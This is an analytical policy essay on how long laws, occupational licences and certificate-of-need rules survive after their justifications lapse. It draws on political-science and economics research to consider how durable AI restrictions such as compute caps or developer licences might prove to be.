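The reversals were also incomplete, since on average the towns that lost the first vote never caught up in conservation funding with the towns that won it. The study can't show much about repeal, because once a town has borrowed money and bought a farm, there is little left to repeal.

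AI bills have persistent advocates as well. If safety groups bring a defeated bill back every session, the first defeat will matter less in the long run than Freitas-Groff's average implies. AI companies could likewise ask for a repeal every session.

### The yearly risk of repeal

If 80% of policies survive for a century and the risk of ending is the same every year, the yearly risk *r* satisfies (1 − *r*)^100 = 0.8, so *r* is about 0.22%, or one policy in 450. At that rate, half of all policies would still be in force after about 310 years. The yearly risk is an average over one century, so it is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

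One reason is that some laws are harder to repeal than others from the start. Suppose 50 laws each have a 2% chance of repeal every year and another 50 have none. In the first year, one law in 100 is repealed, a rate of 1%. After 50 years, only about 18 of the first group remain, alongside all 50 of the second, and the overall rate has fallen to about 0.5% even though no individual law has become safer. An old law may therefore have lasted because it was always hard to repeal, so its survival is little evidence that age protects it.

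A single law's risk of repeal can also change as the law ages. In the 1960s, the economist Anthony Downs thought that bureaus became steadily less likely to die as they aged. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) disagreed in *Political Learning from Rare Events*. In their model, politicians end an agency only after they have learned about it, so its risk does not simply fall with age. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied statutes in their book *Congress in Reverse*. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, they found a similar result, with the chance of repeal starting to rise as soon as the president signs a law.

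Federal programmes end more often than the state policies Freitas-Groff studied. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that Congress routinely restructures and terminates federal programmes. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or ended in each of its first ten years, including a 1% chance of termination. About 15% of programmes end within 20 years, and those that last a decade or so are much more likely to continue unchanged.

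Losing 15% of programmes in 20 years is a rate of about 0.8% a year, nearly four times the rate for the state policies. If that rate stayed constant, about 44% of programmes would last a century. But programmes need money, which Congress can decline to provide. A ban or a licensing rule costs the government little to keep, so the lower rate for state policies may be the better guide to AI restrictions.

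Lewis, a political scientist who studies how agencies end, notes that an abolished agency's functions usually move to another agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the commission's remaining work. An AI regulator could likewise be abolished while developers' duties stayed the same.

### Elections and repeal

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled a database of major congressional repeals over more than 130 years and found that repeals spike when the majority party is united and has returned to power after a long time in the minority. Their example is the Republican takeover of Congress in the 1994 elections. In LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, they describe a statistical model of how long laws survive. A law was more likely to be repealed as voters removed the coalition that had passed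 it, and less likely the further apart the House and Senate were.

Party politics had the largest effects in the model. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* describes repeals as "long-term contests between two great 'teams'". In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa writes that after every presidential election the new majority arrives with a list of its predecessors' laws to repeal. The Affordable Care Act was on the Republican list for years because Republicans opposed it, and they did not claim that Americans no longer needed health care. A new majority could likewise repeal an AI restriction while the danger remained, or a restriction could outlast the danger because its supporters kept winning elections.

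Berry and colleagues also argue that Congress is most likely to cut or end a programme when its partisan make-up differs substantially from that of the Congress that created it. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend significant federal laws passed under divided government, or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart, than those passed by a strong and unified coalition. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the odds of amendment.

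Disagreement between the chambers when a law passes therefore tends to produce a compromise that someone will want to revise. But later disagreement makes the law harder to repeal, because both chambers have to agree.

Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their AI laws. If Maltzman and Shipan's result carries over from Congress to state legislatures, these laws should be fairly durable, meaning that they stay unamended. An amendment can either strengthen or weaken a law, so this measure doesn't show whether restrictions were loosened. Counting only repeals, however, would leave out New York's early changes to its RAISE Act.

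### The risk after a reason has lapsed

None of these researchers recorded whether or when the safety reason for a law had lapsed, though Freitas-Groff's check on obsolete policies comes closest. The averages include both laws that are still useful and laws that no longer are, and many of the policies that lasted a century may have been worth keeping.

How long an AI restriction outlasts its safety reason depends on its yearly chance of repeal after that reason lapses. The table shows how much difference this chance makes, assuming for simplicity that it stays constant.

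| Yearly chance that the law ends after lapse | Still in force 10 years after lapse | Still in force 30 years after lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (the century average for narrowly passed state policies) | 98% | 94% |
| 1% (early termination risk of federal programmes) | 90% | 74% |
| 5% (hypothetical) | 60% | 21% |
| 20% (hypothetical) | 11% | 0.1% |

The first two rows apply if legislators treat a law that has outlived its reason like any other law, and the last two apply if they notice and respond. The removal of obsolete policies suggests the true rate is higher than 0.22%, but nobody has measured how much higher.

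A researcher could try to measure how a lapsed reason affects a law's survival by comparing the repeal rate of laws whose reasons lapsed on a known date with that of similar laws whose reasons still held. The main difficulty would be deciding when each reason lapsed. The reason for the federal ban on filled milk might have lapsed when the manufacturer added vitamins, which it had done by 1944, or only when shops were lawfully selling very similar products. The ban outlived its reason by at least 28 years if the first date is used, but by far less if the second is.

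## Why a law can stay in force after its reason is gone

Fading attention can explain why nobody repeals a law that most people have forgotten. But some outdated laws stay in force even though legislators argue about them every year, and even when most legislators want to loosen them. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for this, which they developed for tariffs, taxi licences, liquor laws and similar rules, so the AI examples below are only illustrations.

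### Laws that a majority cannot loosen

In a simple model, a law's strictness runs from 0 to 10, and each legislator votes for whichever option is closer to the level they prefer. The median legislator, who has as many colleagues on one side as on the other, wants 5. But loosening the law takes more than a simple majority, and the legislator whose vote is needed to reach the threshold wants 7.

Suppose higher numbers mean stricter laws, most legislators prefer 5, and a legislator who prefers 7 can block any change. If the law is at 6, that legislator already thinks it too lax and votes against moving it to 5, so it stays at 6. If the law is at 9, the legislator has no reason to block a move to 5, because 5 and 9 are equally far from 7. A law at 8 can move only as far as 6, because anything looser would leave the legislator worse off. A moderately outdated law therefore doesn't change at all,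 even though a badly outdated one can change a great deal.

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel developed this model to explain the US Congress. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) argued that gridlock is a predictable result of supermajority rules, whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. If the senators line up from the one who wants the least restriction to the one who wants the most, the 60th senator casts the deciding vote on a bill to loosen a law. If the president vetoes the bill, the 67th senator casts the deciding vote.

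Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, use family leave as an example of gridlock. A majority in Congress wanted to give workers a right to family leave, but the existing policy lay between the median member and the member whose vote was needed to override a veto. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill twice. It became law in 1993, weeks after Bill Clinton took office.

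Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, extended this kind of analysis to other countries. He defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. But a second legislative chamber adds no obstacle if it wants exactly what the first one wants. A British government with a parliamentary majority is a single veto player, so it could repeal an AI law much more easily than the US government could.

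When a safety reason lapses, legislators' preferences change but the law stays where it was. Suppose the law is at 6 on a scale of strictness, the deciding legislator wants 7, and new evidence leads every legislator to want one point less. The deciding legislator now wants 6, so the law doesn't move. If the evidence instead shifts everyone by four points, the median legislator wants 1 and the deciding one wants 3. The deciding legislator would accept anything down to 0, which is as far from 3 as the current law is, so the law can fall to 1. Veto points therefore protect a restriction while people still dispute the danger, or when only part of the danger has gone. They offer much less protection once nearly everyone agrees that the danger has passed.

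Krehbiel's model leaves out parties, interest groups and local spending, and it puts every issue on one scale. In practice, a senator who prefers a strict compute cap might vote to loosen it in return for a research centre in her state. Statistical tests of the model have had mixed results, and the filibuster explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s because senators used it sparingly then.

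### Privileges that someone has paid for

Suppose a government issues a few licences to train large AI models, and each one lets its holder earn $100 million a year more than it could in an open market. Investors who want a 10% return will pay $1 billion for such a licence. A firm that received its licence free and sold it keeps the $1 billion. The buyer earns only an ordinary return, but would lose the whole $1 billion if the government opened the market.

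The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in a 1975 article. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* explains that the gains from a privilege end up in the price of the asset that carries it, so later buyers make only a normal return. By the time anyone proposes repeal, the people who profited may have left the industry, and those who would lose can truthfully say they aren't getting rich. The government can't avoid the problem by banning the sale of licences, because a licensed firm's share price would also include the licence's value.

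The government could buy the licences back. If each one costs customers $130 million a year, ending it is worth $1.3 billion to them at the same 10% rate, so customers could pay the holder $1 billion and still gain $300 million. But taxpayers may object to buying back something the state gave away.

The trap is also weaker if buyers expect that the law may be repealed. If they expect a 10% chance of repeal each year, they will pay only about $500 million for the licence, and its yearly income, which is high relative to that price, compensates them for the risk. If they know that the licence will expire after ten years, they will pay about $614 million, and its value will fall gradually to nothing, though they would still have a reason to lobby for an extension.

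### Firms that invest around a law

The common explanation for why laws last, that they create interest groups which then defend them, is "seriously incomplete" according to *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995). A group strong enough to keep a law was presumably strong enough to get it passed. The law would therefore be in force today even if it had failed at the first vote, so its earlier passage would not explain its survival.

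Coate and Morris argue that the first vote matters because firms spend money adapting to the law. The numbers in this example are invented but satisfy the conditions of their model. A firm earns $10 million a year making AI tools. A proposed law would require outside audits of AI models. The firm could earn $16 million as an auditor with the law in force, but only $5 million without it. Switching businesses in either direction costs $4 million each time. The law costs the public $14 million a year, and the politician who decides on it wants $1.50 in contributions for every dollar of total wealth it destroys.

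| $ million | The firm still makes tools | The firm has become an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| What the law is worth to the firm | 2 | 10 |
| Total wealth the law destroys | 12 | 4 |
| Contribution the politician wants | 18 | 6 |
| Is the law in force next year? | No | Yes |

A toolmaker earns $10 million without the law. With the law, it would earn $16 million as an auditor but pay $4 million to switch, so it would gain only $2 million. A firm that is already an auditor would earn $16 million with the law and $6 million without it, after paying to switch back, so the law is worth $10 million to it. The $8 million difference is twice the switching cost. The politician also asks for less to keep an existing law, because repeal would impose a cost of its own. The law is therefore in force next year only if it was in force this year.

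The effect disappears if switching is free. It also requires an unorganised public, because citizens who pooled their money could outbid the firm. A politician who cared only about public wealth would repeal the law however much the firm had invested.

Freitas-Groff's data on state referendums give this mechanism little support, since he found no sign that policies built up their own backing over time. But he studied state policies of every kind, presumably including many that no firm would reorganise around. The mechanism may matter more for laws that require developers to hold a licence or undergo audits than for the average law.

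Coate and Morris also show that legislators may reject a temporarily useful law because they expect it to persist. Suppose the audits would prevent $20 million of harm in the first year and none in the second. The law would be worth its $14 million cost for one year, but not $28 million for two. Legislators who correctly expect it to last both years do better to reject it and accept the harm.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they would gain

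Suppose 100 people vote on repealing a law, and repeal would make each of them either $1,000 richer or $1,000 poorer. Forty know they would gain. Of the other 60, 20 would gain and 40 would lose, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining, and so expects to lose about $333. Repeal fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the 100 would have gained and the group would have been $20,000 richer overall.

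The example is adapted, with different units, from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991). The voters in that paper aren't risk-averse or irrational. They know exactly how many people would gain from the reform, but not which people.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a change they will regret. In Fernandez and Rodrik's other example, 10 of 100 voters know that they would gain $300. Of the other 90, 20 would gain $300 and 70 would lose $67, but none of them knows which group they are in, so each expects to gain about $15. Everyone votes yes. The 70 who lose money then know that they have lost, and they can reverse the change at the next vote. Voters who reject a beneficial repeal don't find out who would have gained from it, so they will reject it again.

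Fernandez and Rodrik's evidence comes from trade. Authoritarian governments opened their economies in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Business opposed the change in each country but later became the new policy's strongest defender. That fits the theory, but business would also have come to defend the policy if firms had invested in exporting once it was in place, as in Coate and Morris's model. Four countries aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

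In a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone (2001) points out that uncertainty can help a reform as well. If none of the 100 voters knew who would gain from repeal, each would have a 60% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing it. That is an expected gain of $200 each, so repeal would pass unanimously. Repeal fails in the original example because 40 people already know they will win, which leaves the other 60 with worse odds. Ciccone adds that once a reform is in place, some people move into the work that benefits from it and then vote to keep it.

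One remedy is for the winners from repeal to compensate the losers, but the winners are a majority afterwards, and Fernandez and Rodrik note that they could vote to stop paying. A temporary repeal might show who gains, though firms won't spend much to adjust to a change they expect to end. A neighbouring state that has already repealed the same law would provide better evidence.

### Blame for accidents and credit for benefits

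An official who lifts a restriction can expect blame if an accident follows. If she keeps it, the people who would have benefited from its removal may never know, so few complain. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

Suppose lifting a compute cap would bring $2 billion of benefits a year and add a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident. The expected harm is $500 million a year, so lifting the cap would bring a net benefit of $1.5 billion a year. But if the official who decides expects all of the blame for an accident and credit for only a tenth of the benefits, she weighs a gain of $200 million against a loss of $500 million. She will keep the cap unless she expects credit for more than a quarter of the benefits.

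American rules on blood donation fit this pattern. In the early 1980s, before anyone could test blood for HIV, thousands of haemophiliacs caught the virus from blood products. In 1985 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told blood banks to permanently turn away any man who had had sex with another man since 1977. Laboratories began testing donations the same year, and far more sensitive tests followed around 2000. But the lifetime ban lasted until December 2015, when the FDA replaced it with a one-year wait. In April 2020, during severe blood shortages, it cut the wait to three months. Since 2023 it has recommended asking every donor the same questions about recent behaviour.

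Fear of blame is only one possible explanation. The FDA also gave a scientific reason for caution, that a test can miss a very recent infection. That reason supports a wait of some months, but it can't justify turning a man away for something he did decades earlier. The timing of the 2020 change also fits the fear-of-blame explanation, because a blood shortage makes the harm of turning donors away hard to ignore.

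An AI official might likewise be blamed for being too careful if a foreign rival pulled ahead, or if patients could point to a treatment that a compute cap had delayed. The more visible these harms are, the less officials' fear of blame helps keep a restriction in place.

### Bans that prevent people from gathering evidence

In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters who reject a reform don't learn who would have gained from it. A ban on research can likewise stop people from learning whether the danger it was meant to prevent exists.

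Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that models above a compute cap are dangerous, and will lift the cap once that estimate falls below 5%. If the models are dangerous, a contained experiment has a 50% chance of showing it. Three independent experiments that showed no danger would lower the estimate to about 3%. But the cap prohibits training the models that the experiments require, so the estimate stays at 20% and the cap stays in force.

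A law can stay in force partly because it limits the research that might justify changing it. In 1970 Congress put cannabis in the strictest class of controlled drugs, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use. Scientists who wanted to study it needed a special federal registration, and until 2021 they could legally obtain it from only one American grower, the University of Mississippi. In 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration refused to move cannabis to a less strict class, partly because there were too few adequate studies of its medical value.

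Some evidence emerged anyway, because more than twenty states had legalised medical cannabis by then and scientists abroad could study it under other rules. Similarly, if one country capped compute, researchers elsewhere could still study large models, but not if every country able to train such models adopted the cap. Researchers could then study smaller models and extrapolate, though they could easily miss an ability that appears only in larger ones.

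A legislature could exempt licensed experiments from a cap. This is harder for AI than for most drugs, because training the model may itself be the dangerous step, and a thief who copied the model could use it anywhere. A ban may also keep people from discovering that the danger is worse than they thought. The AI laws now in force in Europe and the American states don't forbid training, so they do little to stop people from gathering evidence about the danger.

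### Bootleggers, Baptists and new reasons

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for a type of political coalition, after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday liquor sales without ever having to meet. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a reason they could state in public. Bootleggers supported them because they profited from having no legal competitors one day a week.

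A similar coalition supported the federal ban on filled milk. Dairy farmers wanted protection from a cheaper rival, and they wanted it just as much after the manufacturer added vitamins. The ban's defenders could still cite the risk of confusing shoppers.

A group that profits from a restriction has an incentive to look for a new justification when the old one fails. Owen, an economist who studied regulation, observed that people with a financial stake in a regulatory decision typically "clothe their self-interested positions" in talk of fairness and efficiency. The new reason may also persuade people with no financial stake. States first passed Sunday closing laws to enforce the Christian Sabbath. In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the Supreme Court acknowledged this origin but upheld Maryland's law, because a state may want its residents to share a day of rest.

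If a legislature caps compute to prevent loss of control of AI, the cap's supporters could later defend it as a way to save electricity or protect jobs. A legislator could test the new reason by asking whether she would vote for the cap today for that reason alone.

Such a coalition is most vulnerable when its respectable members leave. If safety campaigners decided the danger had passed and asked for repeal, the firms that benefited from the cap would have to defend their profits openly or find new allies. A coalition can also lose when the government has a higher priority. In Connecticut, legal liquor shops defended the Sunday ban for years because opening a seventh day would raise their costs without adding much to sales. The state ended the ban in 2012, when it was looking for tax revenue.

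### Why wasteful rules sometimes end

Congress and federal agencies removed much of the economic regulation of American transport within a few years around 1980, even though each of these mechanisms makes repeal look unlikely.

Economists already had a theory of why such regulation existed. According to Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, it began with a 1971 article by George Stigler, and its main later developments were articles by Peltzman in 1976 and Gary Becker in 1983. The theory assumes that politicians pursue their own interests, so groups can influence regulation by offering them money or other support. An earlier view held that small, well-organised groups, usually producers, simply captured their regulators. Peltzman recounts elsewhere that this view had spread after 1960s research on electricity and other industries found that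 regulation often failed to serve the public as intended.

Becker and Peltzman gave the people a rule hurts more influence. In Becker's version, groups compete for political favour, and waste weakens the group that benefits from a rule. Suppose a rule brings trucking firms $100 million a year and costs their customers $110 million. The rule stays because the customers are harder to organise. If inefficiency then raises the customers' cost to $200 million while the firms' gain stays the same, the customers have nearly twice as much reason to fight the rule, and the firms have no more reason to defend it. A rule that becomes wasteful enough should therefore eventually be repealed.

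This is compatible with the idea that a law creates its own defenders. In the audit example, the law survives while it costs the public $14 million a year. Once that cost passes about $16.7 million, the politician wants more than $10 million to keep the law, which is more than the law is worth to the firm. The firm's investment makes the law last longer, but a rising public cost can still end it.

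Airlines fit the theory fairly well. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge. Because these airlines couldn't compete on price, they competed on service, with more flights and better meals. This raised their costs and used up much of the profit that high fares would have brought, so they had less to gain from defending the regulation. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the CAB's control and charged roughly half as much on comparable routes. Reformers could use them to show what an open market would look like.

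The CAB began to encourage discount fares in the mid-1970s. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became its chairman in 1977, planned to deregulate gradually but found that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the CAB closed at the end of 1984.

Trucking is much harder for the theory to explain. The Interstate Commerce Commission had controlled entry and rates since 1935, and a firm that wanted to serve a new route often had to buy another firm's certificate. Those certificates were still valuable in the 1970s, so their owners were in Tullock's trap. Trucking firms and the Teamsters union fought reform, but the commission started granting new certificates much more freely, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 wrote the change into law. The old certificates lost most of their value. Congress paid their owners no direct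 compensation, though in 1981 it let them deduct the loss from taxable income over five years.

*Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks*, on transport deregulation, concludes that interest-group theory explains the reforms in air cargo and railways, where the industries wanted them, but not in passenger airlines or trucking. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* compares Peltzman's approach with the account of two political scientists, Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk. In their account, politicians used public hearings to attack agencies that protected industry, and reformers such as Kahn drew on economists' work. Noll's *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* also describes the late-1970s changes as based largely on economic research.

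It also helped reformers that the CAB and the Interstate Commerce Commission could loosen many of their rules without waiting for Congress. Defenders of the old system then needed a new statute to restore it, and the veto points made one hard to pass. If a statute set a compute cap at a fixed number, reformers would need Congress to change it.

Waste alone also doesn't explain when reform happened. About forty states kept regulating trucking within their borders after 1980, even though federal reform had shown the industry could manage without such rules. Most stopped only because Congress overrode them in 1994.

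The main weakness of these precedents for AI is that reformers were removing controls on prices and entry rather than safety rules. Congress greatly expanded environmental, health and safety regulation in the early 1970s, shortly before it began to cut economic regulation, and added more environmental regulation with the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. That doesn't prove that outdated safety rules last longer than outdated economic ones, since many of the safety rules may still be necessary. But when opponents of airline deregulation warned that it would make flying more dangerous, reformers could answer that the Federal Aviation Administration would keep its separate safety rules. A developer that wants an AI safety restriction repealed can give a similar answer only if another safeguard would remain.

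## Licences and entry permits: the record of repeal

Most American laws that require official permission to enter a line of work are still in force, though airlines and trucking were exceptions. The surviving laws include thousands of state licensing requirements for jobs such as cutting hair or fitting glasses, and laws in most states that require a permit to open a hospital. They are the closest precedents for a licence to develop AI.

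### Eight removals in forty years

An occupational licence is permission a person must get from the state before doing a particular job. *What new data tell us about the growth of occupational licensure* (Cramer and Nunn, 2025) reports that perhaps 5% of American workers held one in the 1950s, and about 22% do today.

Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, tried to find every licence that a state had abolished in the previous 40 years. Nobody keeps a central list, so they searched the records of state audit committees and the reports of the Council on Licensure, Enforcement and Regulation. They found eight cases, though they accept that they may have missed some. Alabama had stopped licensing barbers and interior designers. Colorado had stopped licensing funeral directors, private investigators and egg candlers, who inspect eggs by holding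 them up to a light. Virginia had stopped licensing naturopaths, and Minnesota and Wisconsin had each stopped licensing watchmakers.

Legislatures chose only six of the eight repeals. Courts struck down the other two licences, for Colorado's private investigators in 1977 and Alabama's interior designers in 2004. Some of the six had few licence holders left to defend them. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths when it stopped licensing them in 1972, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers in 1983. Egg candlers were also declining in number, and the wholesalers who employed them already had a commercial reason to sell good eggs.

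In four of the eight cases, supporters later tried to restore the licence. Alabama's first bill for barbers came 17 years after the repeal and Virginia's bill for naturopaths came 39 years after, although Thornton and Timmons write that these attempts came "soon afterward". The Virginia bill failed after the state's medical society opposed it. Alabama's barbers got their licence back in 2013 with the support of cosmetologists, who also cut hair and benefit when fewer people are allowed to do so.

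Colorado restored both of its contested licences after long campaigns. It had abolished its 70-year-old funeral board in the early 1980s, and the state's own review office repeatedly advised against bringing licensing back. Then authorities found more than 190 decomposing bodies at a funeral home in Penrose, according to The Colorado Sun's *Can funeral directors operate without licenses in Colorado* (2025). The House voted 59 to 3 and the Senate 32 to 3 to restore the licence, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Regulate Mortuary Science Occupations* (2024). Police arrested the home's owners under existing law, and it remained unclear whether a licence would have prevented the scandal.

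Colorado introduced a voluntary licence for private investigators in 2011 and soon made it compulsory, but the law had an expiry date. In 2020 the legislature voted to renew it, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed the renewal, so the licence lapsed. He argued that past reviews had shown the law was no longer useful, according to Colorado Politics' *Polis vetoes bills on license plates, regulations for private eyes* (2020). Without the expiry date, Polis would have needed a repeal from the same legislature that had voted to renew the law.

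### Why reviews seldom ended a licence

About 36 states have passed sunset laws since the 1970s. Typically, a licensing board expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and officials first review whether the public still needs the licence. Thornton and Timmons found that reviewers usually recommended keeping the licence, and that legislatures usually overruled them when they recommended ending it.

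Hawaii's legislative auditor recommended at least three times from the 1980s onwards that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers. The legislature voted to continue each time. It also rejected the auditor's advice on mechanics, bail bond agents, opticians and public-health inspectors. In 1982, 1992 and 2012, reviewers in Maryland advised ending the licence for foresters, but the state kept it each time. Georgia's legislature set expiry dates for several boards in 1977 and then cancelled them as the dates approached.

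Licence holders have a much stronger reason to turn up for a renewal vote than a customer who pays a dollar too much for a haircut. Closing a licensing board also saves the state no money, because boards generally cover their costs from fees and some bring in a surplus. When an Indiana legislator proposed ending several licences in 2012, opponents claimed that the state would lose more than $1 million in fees, and he withdrew the bill within a week. The reviews were easier to get rid of than the licences. They take up a lot of legislators' time, and about half of the states with sunset laws later repealed or suspended those laws.

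Thornton and Timmons also cite a "ratchet" that the economist William White described. Suppose a state starts licensing barbers and exempts those already working. No barber has to leave, so prices rise only slowly, as older barbers retire and fewer people replace them. If the state later abolishes the licence, newcomers can open shops at once and prices can fall within months. Barbers therefore lose more in the first year of repeal than they gained in the first year of the licence, so they fight harder against repeal than they did for the licence. The transitional gains trap adds to this, because later barbers had to complete 1,000 hours or more of compulsory schooling to enter the trade. An AI licence that exempted existing models would create a similar imbalance.

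### Removals since 2015

US states have become more willing to end occupational licences. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, a preliminary update by Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons (2021), counted 35 removals in seven states between 2015 and 2020, more than four times as many as in the previous 40 years. One Rhode Island budget act accounts for 20 of the 35.

That act may have ended fewer licences than were counted. Kukaev and his co-authors list physical therapist assistants among the occupations it freed from licensing, but Cramer and Nunn's data, which run to 2020, show all 50 states licensing them. Some of the other removals took nothing away from anyone. In 2020 Idaho abolished its licence for "cemeterians". In about 30 years it had never issued one or appointed anyone to the board. A more substantial reform in Florida the same year let people design commercial interiors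 without a licence, although many interior designers had testified against earlier versions of the bill.

States remove only a small share of their occupational licences each year. Cramer and Nunn report that an occupation licensed in one year between 1950 and 2020 was still licensed the next year 99.9% of the time. The removal rate was highest in the 1970s, at 0.2% a year, and practically zero from 2001 to 2010. According to the Institute for Justice's *Results* (2022), states ended 26 of 2,759 licences for lower-income occupations between 2017 and 2022, and created 16 new ones. The removal rate was therefore about 0.19% a year, close to the 0.22% that Freitas-Groff's data imply for state policies in general.

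Like the averages for state policies, these rates don't show how long a licence lasts once its reason has gone. The Cato Institute's *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, a brief by the economist Nicholas Carollo and colleagues, suggests that the case for some licences may be weaker now because technology and the work have changed. That is plausible, but the brief doesn't identify which licences, or when their reasons lapsed.

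The reason for some licences may have been weak from the start. The Institute for Justice collected 494 "sunrise" reviews, in which officials in 15 states assessed proposals to regulate an occupation between 1985 and 2017. Trade and professional associations initiated at least 83% of the reviews, and consumer advocates 4%. Reviewers declined to recommend a licence in about 80% of cases. Legislatures still enacted 84 of 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended, on average eight years after the review.

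The institute is a law firm that campaigns against licensing and sues states over it, though the verdicts it counted came from state officials. The 83% may partly reflect the procedure, since reviews often begin with an application and consumers seldom organise to file one. The eight-year delay is more striking. An association can lose, wait for different legislators and ask again, while the reviewers have usually moved on.

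### Certificate-of-need laws

A certificate of need is a state's approval to open or expand a health facility or, in some states, to buy expensive equipment. The applicant has to show that the community needs the service. Cavanaugh (2026), in *CON Quarterly*, points out that this is a separate question from whether the applicant is competent to provide it. The certificate is therefore more purely a barrier to entry than most licences.

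The laws date from a time when Medicare and many private insurers paid hospitals whatever their services cost. A hospital that built beds it didn't need could pass on the cost, so planners hoped to hold down spending by limiting construction. They also hoped to spread services more fairly. New York passed the first such law in the 1960s, and in 1974 Congress threatened to withhold health funds from states that didn't follow. By 1982 every state except Louisiana had a programme.

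In 1983 Medicare began paying a fixed price for each type of case, so hospitals bore much more of the cost of unnecessary beds themselves. Congress repealed the federal mandate in 1986. The original reason for the laws arguably lapsed a little later than 1983, because Medicare kept reimbursing hospitals separately for their buildings until it began phasing that out in 1991. About a dozen states dropped their certificate-of-need laws in the 1980s, but 35 states and Washington, DC, still had them in 2026, according to *States overhaul certificate-of-need laws* (2026), a report from HFMA, an association of health finance managers.

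| | Yearly rate of removal | Share left after 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational licences, 1950–2020 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Licences for lower-income occupations, 2017–2022 | 0.19% | 94% |
| Certificate-of-need laws, 1982–2026 | 0.76% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the number of states with the law fell steadily from 49 to 35. It counts only complete repeal, though many states have kept the law while exempting more and more services. Of all the rows, it comes closest to measuring whether laws survive after the reasons for them lapse, though defenders of these laws would say the reasons still hold.

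Those defenders are mostly hospitals, and their main argument today is that profitable surgery pays for charity care. Suppose a hospital earns $10 million a year from routine surgery and loses $8 million treating uninsured patients. If a new surgery centre takes half of the profitable operations, the hospital's $2 million surplus becomes a $3 million loss, and it may have to close or turn patients away. John Lewin, an adviser to Hawaii's governor, made this argument in 2026 against exempting surgery centres. Martin Chaney, who runs a hospital system in rural Tennessee, warned that without certificates, hospitals would expand where patients are well insured and leave rural areas with less.

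The concern is reasonable, but it is very different from the argument Congress accepted in 1974, which was that the certificates would keep costs down. This defence relies on the certificates protecting some hospitals' profits. A state that wanted to fund charity care could also pay for it directly from taxes.

Officials have found other uses for the laws. Maureen Hensley-Quinn of the National Academy for State Health Policy said in CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws* that some states regretted repeal because they had used the applications to learn who owned their hospitals. In 2026 legislators in Maine and Maryland proposed extending certificate review to deals involving private equity investors, which was not a purpose of the laws in the 1970s. Maine's Senate rejected its bill, and hospital groups objected to both.

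Research on costs has gone against certificate-of-need laws, although many of the people who summarise it want repeal. The Knee Center's *Rhode Island's Reform to Health Care Regulations Deliver a Win for Patients* describes a large body of work that finds no reliable reduction in spending. *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the libertarian Cato Institute reviewed almost 130 studies in 2026 and reached a similarly unfavourable view. Comparisons between states are difficult because those that kept the laws differ in other ways. By one Knee Center estimate, states that ended certificates for hospitals had about 4% more hospital facilities after two decades. If that is right, the certificates had kept out few hospitals, and repeal didn't cause the building boom that planners feared.

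### Federal money and Tennessee

The 1974 law shows how well federal money can spread a restriction. Withdrawing the threat of losing that money in 1986 did much less to end the restriction, because by then each state had its own statute and its own hospitals defending it. In 2025 Congress used money to encourage states to loosen their rules, through a five-year, $50 billion rural health programme. The programme gives half the money to states in equal shares and distributes the rest partly according to their policies. States' applications earn more points if they have few certificate-of-need rules or promise to cut them. A state that breaks its promise may have to return money.

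CBS News counts six states that said they would revisit their certificate-of-need laws. HFMA counts 17, perhaps because it includes changes that need only new regulations. Tennessee has gone furthest. Governor Bill Lee promised in the state's application to end the certificate requirement by January 2027, and one of his policy directors warned legislators that the state could lose some of the $207 million it had been awarded, according to Becker's ASC's *Trump administration targets CON laws*. In April 2026 the legislature voted to end the requirement for most hospitals.

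The federal money probably got the bill passed, but Tennessee was already loosening its certificate-of-need rules. *Tennessee Passes Legislation to Modify the State's Certificate of Need Rules* (Trompeter, 2024) describes a law Lee signed in May 2024 that exempted more providers. The 2026 bill dates from February 2025, months before the federal programme existed. The state hospital association had opposed the 2024 law but stayed neutral on the 2026 bill, while the head of HCA Healthcare, the country's largest hospital company, campaigned for repeal. HCA wants to expand, and had recently needed a certificate to build a hospital 20 minutes from one of Chaney's.

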